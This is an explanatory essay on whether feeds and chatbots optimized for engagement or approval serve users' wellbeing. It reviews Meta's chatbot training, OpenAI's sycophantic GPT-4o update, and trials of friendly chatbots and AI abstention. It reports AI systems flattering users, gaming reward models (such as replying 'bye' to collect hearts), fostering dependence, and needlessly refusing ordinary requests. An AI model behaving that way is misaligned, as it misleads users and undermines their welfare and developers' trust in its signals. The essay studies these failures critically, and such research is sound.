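The participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so adding a limit button to an app would probably have a smaller effect. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020, and the experiment cannot show how the results would differ now.

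### Do people want the posts that keep them there?

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend longer on a timeline ranked by predicted engagement than on one that shows the newest posts first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also prefer the posts this ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from, and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

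Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological timeline, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm selected much angrier tweets and made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. It also made them slightly happier, by 0.12, and increased sadness and anxiety by similar amounts. These results show that a timeline can hold people's attention for longer while making them feel worse in several ways. The figures can't simply be added up to find the overall effect on how people felt, because a standard deviation of anger may not be as bad as a standard deviation of happiness is good.

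Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user had asked for more like them. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A feed that follows people's stated wishes may therefore serve them better by their own account while showing them less disagreement. The researchers could not test whether users would have welcomed more civil posts from the other side, because they had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from.

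In newer experiments, researchers ask people what they want before building the feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one based on an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed in 48% of comparisons and the baseline in 29%, and had no preference in the rest. A more structured manual method did not reliably beat the baseline (33% to 28%). How researchers ask appears to matter, and even an interview does not always produce a feed that people prefer to the baseline.

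In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imaginary people according to those people's values. The paper concludes that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. The task is a good way to find out what people think a feed should prioritize, but it removes almost all temptation because participants aren't choosing what they themselves will read.

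### Wanting, liking and checking

Dopamine can make rats want a reward more without making them enjoy it more. If feeds can have the same effect on people, heavy users should report more wanting but no more liking. *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2021) found this pattern among 240 young adults, mostly students. It measured wanting with four statements about urges to use social media and liking with four about enjoying it. Wanting correlated strongly with problematic use (0.63) and with how often people checked their accounts (0.57). Liking had almost no correlation with either (−0.04 and 0.02).

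Some of the correlation with problematic use may come from overlap between the questions. The researchers adapted their measure of problematic use from the criteria for substance addiction, so someone who reports strong urges is likely to score highly on both scales. Checking frequency is a more independent measure, although participants reported that themselves too.

In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) repeated their earlier comparison with a larger sample of 411 young adults. They again found that wanting predicted checking and problematic use better than liking did, but liking was a slightly better predictor of how many hours people spent on social media. Together, wanting and liking explained only about 7% of the variation in hours, so total time is a poor measure of either. Frequent checking may be a better sign of strong wanting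 than long use is.

In the same study, participants pressed keys to move towards or away from logos on a screen. They moved towards social media logos faster (666 milliseconds on average) than towards logos such as Maps or Weather (784 milliseconds). Participants who showed this tendency more strongly checked their accounts slightly more often but did not have more problematic use. An automatic pull towards these apps seems to be common among young adults, most of whom have no serious problem with them.

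File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) measured wanting differently in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, by asking how much willpower people would need to resist. Across four kinds of substance and ten behaviours, including social media use, people who used more reported more wanting but not more liking. The researchers asked people only about things they already thought they did too much, so the result may not hold for ordinary use. Like the two studies of young adults, this one compares different people at one time, so none of these studies can show whether use increased the wanting or people with strong urges used more to begin with.

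In Wadsley and Ihssen's *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* (2023), 51 students agreed to give up social media for a week and reported their mood and cravings several times a day. If heavy use resembled drug dependence, their cravings should have risen, but they did not. Negative mood, boredom and positive mood all decreased. These changes may roughly cancel out on the hedonic target. Only 35 students provided usable mood data, so the study could have missed a modest rise in craving.

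### Habit, enjoyment and the word "addiction"

Many heavy users are content with their use. About 42% of the participants in the 2020 experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that habits can also be useful, because people may keep using an app after learning to get more out of it or investing in it.

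People also call themselves addicted more often than clinical criteria support. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample of 411, 29.9% believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6.2% met the proposed criteria. In 2025, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood of the University of Southern California reported a similar gap among 1,204 American adults who used Instagram. According to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*, 18% at least partly agreed they were addicted, while about 2% had symptoms consistent with addiction. Anderson and Wood attribute most excessive use to habit, as Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* reports, and warn that the addiction label may make people think worse of their own use. Over three years, American news outlets used the phrase "social media addiction" in 4,383 articles and "social media habit" in only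 50.

Even the clinical criteria may classify too many people as addicted. Wadsley and Ihssen cite a study by Satchell and colleagues, who applied the usual addiction questions to time spent with friends offline and found that 69% of people would qualify as addicted to their friends.

This is a good reason to doubt surveys that ask people whether they are addicted, or even whether they use their phones too much, since they may be repeating what they have read. It is a weaker objection to the experiment with time limits, in which people gave up money for the tool and kept using it for weeks. A low rate of addiction is also consistent with the 31% estimate, because most participants used the apps only somewhat more than they would have without self-control problems, which people can do without meeting any clinical criteria.

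Habitual use also scores differently on the three targets. Suppose someone feels no urge to open Instagram but does so on the bus every morning and mildly enjoys it. This is a small gain on the hedonic target and no loss on the craving target. It is a loss on the preference target only if the person would rather have spent the journey some other way.

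## What happens when chatbots are trained on approval and engagement?

A chatbot writes new replies instead of choosing among existing posts as a feed does, so training can change its tone, the length of its replies, how readily it agrees and whether it ends with a question. Developers have trained chatbots on approval, meaning what users click (a thumbs up, a heart), and on engagement, meaning how much people use the product. Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of the results.

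### Meta's engagement loop

Meta lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create AI characters and chat with them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company took the underlying language model through fifteen versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Their stated goal was broader and deeper engagement. Each version after the launch went through roughly the same loop:

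1. Meta collects conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and thins them out so that no single character supplies more than 3%.
2. Trained annotators see two possible replies and choose the more engaging one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and other models learn to predict what users do, such as clicking a thumbs up.
3. The chat model learns to imitate the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. Reinforcement learning then pushes it further towards high scores.
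4. Engineers compare the new version with the old one offline and then in a seven-day A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and the old one to another. The version that Meta deploys supplies the conversations for the next round.

The A/B tests mainly measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. For example, if people chatted with the old version on two days a week, Meta's largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, would raise that to about 2.2 days. If those who chatted sent 50 messages, the largest gain in depth, 19.4%, would raise that to about 60. These gains came from different versions, but seven of the eight versions after the launch improved both measures.

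Some of these changes were probably good for users on any view of what benefits them. Between the second version and the eighth, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so users who set up a character more often got the one they wanted. Needless refusals of users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5% by the last version.

Images are harder to judge. Letting users ask for them raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which could also add unrequested images, raised breadth by another 2.1%, although it included other changes too. Engagement would rise whether an unrequested image was a pleasant surprise or worked like the unreliable cues that attract rats more than reliable ones do.

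### The twelfth version

Before releasing a version, Meta's engineers used reward models to compare its replies with the old version's replies to the same prompts. Successful versions usually scored higher in 50–65% of comparisons. The twelfth version scored higher in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, which looked like the biggest improvement so far, but in the A/B test engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

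The new version had won only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from Meta's internal testers, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Emoji use had also risen sharply. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of a problem and aim for about 60%.

Meta could catch this failure because it could check the reward model against engagement, but it had no such check on engagement itself. A version that kept people chatting by making them restless for the next reply would have counted as a success in the A/B test, and the 65% rule would not have flagged it.

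For example, one user signal came from a model that Meta trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, on the reasoning that this indicates "engaging and satisfactory content". By that measure, the tenant who was still typing at eleven would count as satisfied with about forty replies. So would a user who writes back to complain that an answer is wrong, but not one who gets a perfect letter and closes the app.

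Nie and colleagues did decide that user signals were unsafe to optimize directly, though mainly because the signals were easy to game:

- People often skip the thumbs up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- They tend to click at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so their clicks reward flattery.
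- The balance of positive and negative clicks differs between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict clicks by recognizing the kind of chat, without judging the reply.
- The predictions also depended too much on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

They ended up using the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only as extra scores when selecting replies for the chat model to imitate. This optimizes for those signals less strongly than reinforcement learning would, but it still selects replies partly because they keep people typing.

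### Training on hearts

Another team at Meta did optimize a user signal directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, on the hearts that users can attach to replies. Users heart about one reply in a thousand. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to keep using the assistant. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and someone who already likes the assistant has reason both to click hearts and to come back.

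The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the assistant, which differed only in the weight on hearts, on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
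| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness percentages are harder to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero, but the scores clearly got worse as the weight on hearts increased.

Users tend to heart the last reply of a conversation. A reply containing "bye" was therefore twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart, and the assistant learned to say goodbye. In one example it answered a greeting with a farewell, and in another it responded to repeated gibberish with one goodbye after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

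Training on approval and training on engagement can therefore favor opposite responses. Once the letter was finished, an assistant trained on hearts might well have wished the tenant good night, which was the better response on both the preference and craving scores. An assistant selected for continued conversation would have offered to explain the rules on deposits. Neither response would have been based on information about the tenant's sleep.

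Training on hearts also made the assistant more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to correct for the low scores on refusals, and they recommend using the heart score only alongside other checks, including one for accuracy.

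### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a much larger audience. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them without justification. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

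The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because these changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. But OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

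Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation at that stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the release, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

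In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but long-term ratings will also reward it if they don't.

Users seem to differ on whether they want praise from chatbots. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found the praise irritating and wanted direct answers. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation and valued it as emotional support. About 1.4% of the discussion raised worries about addiction, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the figure comes from counting keywords and people who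 post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users.

### Does flattery leave people worse off?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on how flattery affects people, which the GPT-4o episode could not show because OpenAI did not set out to measure it. They first tested how often eleven chatbot models endorsed something a user had done. Across three sets of queries, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

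One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The posts were selected because the community had judged their writers to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

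The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

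The table shows how the supportive replies changed people's answers, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. In both the first imagined-conflict experiment and the live chat, those who received supportive replies were also 13% more willing to use the same chatbot for similar questions. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and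 others that an AI had. Those told it was from an AI thought less of the reply, but it influenced them just as much.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from people's reaction to being told off. In the live chats, nobody knew whether the participant had been at fault, so feeling more in the right was not always a mistake. The "dependence" in the title was measured by trust and a stated intention to return, straight after one conversation. The experiments did not track whether people came back.

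They also measured participants' intentions towards other people more than participants' own welfare. Being told that one was right may be pleasant that evening but lead to the loss of a friendship later, so the overall hedonic effect could be positive or negative. The result is clearer under the preference target for anyone who sincerely wanted to know whether they had behaved badly. They did not get an honest answer and had no way of noticing. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so their high ratings show only that they believed their preference had been fulfilled.

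A chatbot's agreement might end a person's nagging worry about the quarrel, or the person might learn to return to the chatbot whenever the worry comes back. The experiments were too short to distinguish these effects on craving.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support for the explanation that models become sycophantic because people reward flattery. It checked how often people preferred the more agreeable of two chatbot answers in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and almost absent in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement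 appeared where the user was right.

But there are important exceptions. When users of Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Voters in Chatbot Arena choose the answer they like, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's raters may have been thinking more explicitly about values. Training can therefore reward or penalize the same kind of flattery, depending on whom developers ask and how.

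Even a weak preference could have a considerable effect after training. In the HH-RLHF pairs where one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, a reward model that fitted those choices would give the agreeable answer about 0.35 points more:

*ln(35.5 / 24.9) ≈ 0.35*

That is a small bonus, but a chatbot could earn it in every reply where it can agree with the user. Strong optimization could then turn raters' mild preference for agreement into consistent agreement by the model, unless something else in the reward offsets the bonus, as OpenAI's main reward signal apparently did before the April update.

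Sycophancy also has causes other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points without any further training. A developer could stop using thumbs-up data and still have a sycophantic product, especially if it remembers its users.

### Where approval is good evidence

Much of chatbots' usefulness comes from training on approval. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, raters preferred the answers of a model trained on human judgements to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that lacked this training. This result is also a measure of approval, but most of the requests were ordinary, and there is little reason to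 think the raters misjudged which answers did what the prompt asked.

Approval is good evidence that an answer works when the user can check the answer before rating it. A programmer can run the code, a tenant who asked for a letter can read it, and a person who attended a meeting can tell whether a summary leaves out the main decision. OpenAI still regards thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Approval is less reliable when a user asks for a summary of a report they don't intend to read.

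In a conversation about loneliness or a quarrel, often the only way to judge an answer is by how it feels. Nie and colleagues note that developers of work assistants have objective tests and checkable rewards, while developers of social chatbots have vague and subjective goals. Developers therefore depend most on users' reactions in the conversations where those reactions are least reliable. Training on hearts also increased hearts the most in these conversations.

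### What developers say they aim for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. At the same time, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It expects people whom the product really helps to subscribe for the long term.

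OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. In a March 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI said that it also contains promises about training, including an intention to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue. This broader commitment rules out some bad objectives, but a hedonist, a desire theorist and Gloor could all endorse "user benefit" and still disagree about what the model should do in a particular conversation.

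Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its model Claude, comes closer to separating liking from wanting. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging the way a good friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. This standard concerns people's reasons for returning, which a log of visits does not record. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals.

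These two companies' aims are quite different from that of Nie and colleagues at Meta, for whom engagement was both the goal and the measure of success. How much this difference matters in practice depends on what each company measures when it decides whether a new model is better. If OpenAI relied mainly on return visits, its models could drift towards whatever brings people back, despite its stated aim.

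### Can return visits tell liking from wanting?

Return visits have one clear advantage over session length. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can prolong a session, but people stay away once they expect a visit to leave them worse off. If chatbots work the same way, a return visit shows that the user expects to gain something.

The number of returning users doesn't measure how much a chatbot benefits them. A company that relied only on this count could rate a chatbot that barely benefits its users as highly as one that benefits them a great deal.

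People also open apps partly out of habit rather than by considered decision, as the payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested. Each check of a social media account is a return visit, and in Ihssen and Wadsley's survey, frequent checking was associated with wanting but not with liking. However, Meta's users were more likely to stay if they gave more hearts, so returning may track liking to some extent. That correlation is weak evidence, because users may give a heart to express gratitude, be polite or end a conversation.

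OpenAI's other criterion, whether people did what they came for, would catch some of the cases that return visits miss, such as a chatbot that kept the tenant talking after the letter was done. But it fails when the request is part of the problem. Noshin and colleagues quote a ChatGPT user with anxiety who asked for figures about illnesses, even though such figures tended to set off a spiral of worry. The chatbot supplied them without question and sometimes offered more. Such a user gets what they came for each time and may well be back the next day, so these exchanges would count as successes on both of OpenAI's measures. They would count as losses on the craving score, and probably on the hedonic score too.

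Users can visit a chatbot more often while enjoying it less, so a developer would have to measure liking and wanting separately. The simplest way is to ask users how much they enjoyed their conversations and how strongly they feel pulled to have another. A single survey could not show whether the chatbot had caused the pull, so researchers have to assign people at random to different chatbots and repeat the questions over weeks, as they did in a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI.

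## Does repeated chatbot use raise wanting without raising wellbeing?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave British adults chatbots that differed in friendliness. For four weeks, they asked participants how much they liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended. Participants liked the friendlier chatbots more at first, but that difference shrank by more than half, while people grew sadder when conversations ended.

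The researchers call the friendly behaviour "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, confides more as the weeks pass and shows an interest in the user's life.

### A dial for friendliness

The easiest way to make a chatbot friendlier is to instruct it in words, but a participant can undo that by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, the researchers changed the activations like this:

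*steered activations = original activations + λ × v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose, which the experimenter can set to any number. To find *v*, the researchers used language models to write thousands of conversations, each with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. They then trained *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the distant one less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite.

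The trials used five doses, from −1 (formal and impersonal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users demanded a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model's friendliness changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given written instructions.

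However, the dial also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. People with a friendly chatbot therefore probably received more flattery, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28.

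### Twenty conversations in a month

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, recruited to match the British population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (emotional and personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the last one. In a separate trial, 1,506 adults had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between one session and twenty are weaker than comparisons between doses.

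Participants rated liking after every conversation, on scales from "boring" to "engaging" and from "dislike" to "like". The study measured wanting with a single weekly statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing.

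The table compares the two friendly doses with the two distant ones. All scales run from 0 to 100. The last row comes from the end of the trial, and the others are averages over the month.

| Rating | Friendly minus distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
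| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people finding the friendly chatbots less engaging over time, and the rest from people finding the distant ones more engaging. Most preference training compares replies within single conversations, so a developer relying on it would see something like the 11-point lead but not its decline.

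Sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendlier chatbots. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with good marriages and friendships, where excitement also fades and attachment also grows, but people usually come to feel better understood.

A friendliness dose of 0.5 produced the most engagement, the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship, while a dose of 1 put some people off. Of the five doses in the trial, 0.5 is also the closest to the median 2025 model.

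After the month, the friendly and distant groups had the same emotional health, and their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error. The estimates are precise, so a large benefit from friendliness is unlikely. Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show whether people would have been better or worse off without one.

People who discussed their feelings finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Only the politics group had improved relative to people who had just one session. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who discussed their feelings missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

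### Who wanted it more and liked it less?

The researchers also estimated the trend in each person's ratings and sorted people by whether wanting and liking rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23.0% of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less. But wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would show both by chance if the two changes were unrelated (0.682 × 0.411). The actual share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. The figure also doesn't reflect the size of each change, so someone whose liking slipped by a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot.

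The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour matters. Kirk and colleagues express it as a "number needed to harm", which epidemiologists use for the side effects of drugs:

*Number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)*

If 15% of people who take a drug get headaches, compared with 10% of those who take a placebo, the number needed to harm is 1/0.05, or 20. For every 20 people who take the drug, one more person gets a headache than if they had all taken the placebo.

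For every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot rather than a distant one, about one more person showed the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking. Together with the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with friendly chatbots showed the pattern, against just over 20% of people with distant ones. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional matters with a friendly chatbot and people who discussed politics with a distant one. There, it was about one more person in every 11, which implies roughly 27% against 18%.

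"Harm" here means only this pattern of ratings, not a diagnosis or an injury. The first result is borderline because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a test for an increase only. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.05, the usual cut-off. The second result is firmer, but nearly a fifth of people had the pattern even with a distant chatbot and a political topic, so a chatbot doesn't need to behave like a friend to produce it.

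### Is sadness at parting a kind of wanting?

Berridge and Robinson infer wanting from what an animal does to get a reward. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked on a fixed schedule and for pay, so they had no chance to pursue extra conversations. Kirk and colleagues instead infer wanting from sadness at an ending, but people are often sad when a holiday ends simply because they liked it. A person can also feel a strong pull to open an app without feeling sad when they close it.

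Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Sadness about losing access is different from a pull that grows stronger each week. Some of the sadness may also have been about the study ending, since it was paid and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed it. A jump in the last week would tilt many of the individual trends upwards, so it probably inflates the 23.0% as well.

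Both groups faced the ending, so it can't easily explain the difference between those who used friendly chatbots and those who used distant ones. But the reported trends imply that this difference grew by only about three points out of 100 over the month.

To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose whether to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. In all, 44% did, and the odds were twice as high after a month as after a single session. People with friendly chatbots were no more likely overall to say goodbye than people with distant ones. Many people with the most distant chatbot said goodbye, and 15.8% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, so saying goodbye does not always show attachment.

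The intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, because the question was not about a parting. A month of friendly conversation raised this intention relative to a month of distant conversation, but a single session made no detectable difference a month later. But a stated intention is closer to what Berridge calls cognitive desire than to incentive salience, and nobody tracked whether participants went on to use AI companions.

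The trial therefore gives good evidence that friendliness makes people miss a chatbot more without improving their health. It gives weaker evidence that wanting and liking separate, as in incentive-sensitization theory, because people still found the friendly chatbots more engaging on the last day. They may have missed them more partly because they liked them more.

Whether the friendly chatbots did better than the distant ones depends on which of the three welfare targets is used. On the hedonic target they did slightly better, because they improved people's mood straight after a conversation by about 2.5 points more out of 100, although this benefit faded. On the craving target they probably did worse, if sadness at parting includes a felt need for the conversation to continue. On the preference target, the result depends on whether the new wish for AI companionship is fulfilled.

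### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Researchers can learn what a chatbot replaces by taking it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in May 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use named by 84.4% of participants.

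Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. During the two weeks, they met more people in person and felt better supported. The time they spent working did not measurably change, and neither did their emotional state or broader wellbeing.

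Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who use AI for practical tasks lose some of the contact they would have had by asking each other for help. The tenant, for example, might have phoned a friend who had once recovered a deposit, and they might then have talked about other things. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas. But only 7.7% of written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

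The abstainers' emotional state did not measurably worsen during two weeks without AI assistants, which suggests that ordinary users do not strongly crave them. Two weeks after regaining access, the abstainers reported using AI less than the one-day group did. ChatGPT records showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to confirm. In Wadsley and Ihssen's study, the students who gave up social media for a week showed no rise in craving.

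However, Zhao and colleagues did not measure craving, and they recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who would have found abstaining very hard had a reason not to take part. The effect on loneliness is also small enough for other differences between the groups to matter:

- About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group. Adjusting for this gave similar results.
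- The two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group.
- Participants knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to feel less lonely.

The benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day people had spent with AI, but it was larger for those with older accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may have become a bigger part of these people's routines, but account age is a rough measure of that.

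### People take the advice and feel no better for it

OpenAI says it judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for. Someone who asks for advice, gets it and acts on it would seem to count as a success. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such people are also better off. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

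Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. The rate stayed above 60% even when the problem was severe or the advice had serious consequences. Right after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group. By the follow-up, that difference had disappeared, and wellbeing in both groups was roughly back to its starting level.

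People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Following advice may help, or people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The researchers could not randomly assign people to follow the advice, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

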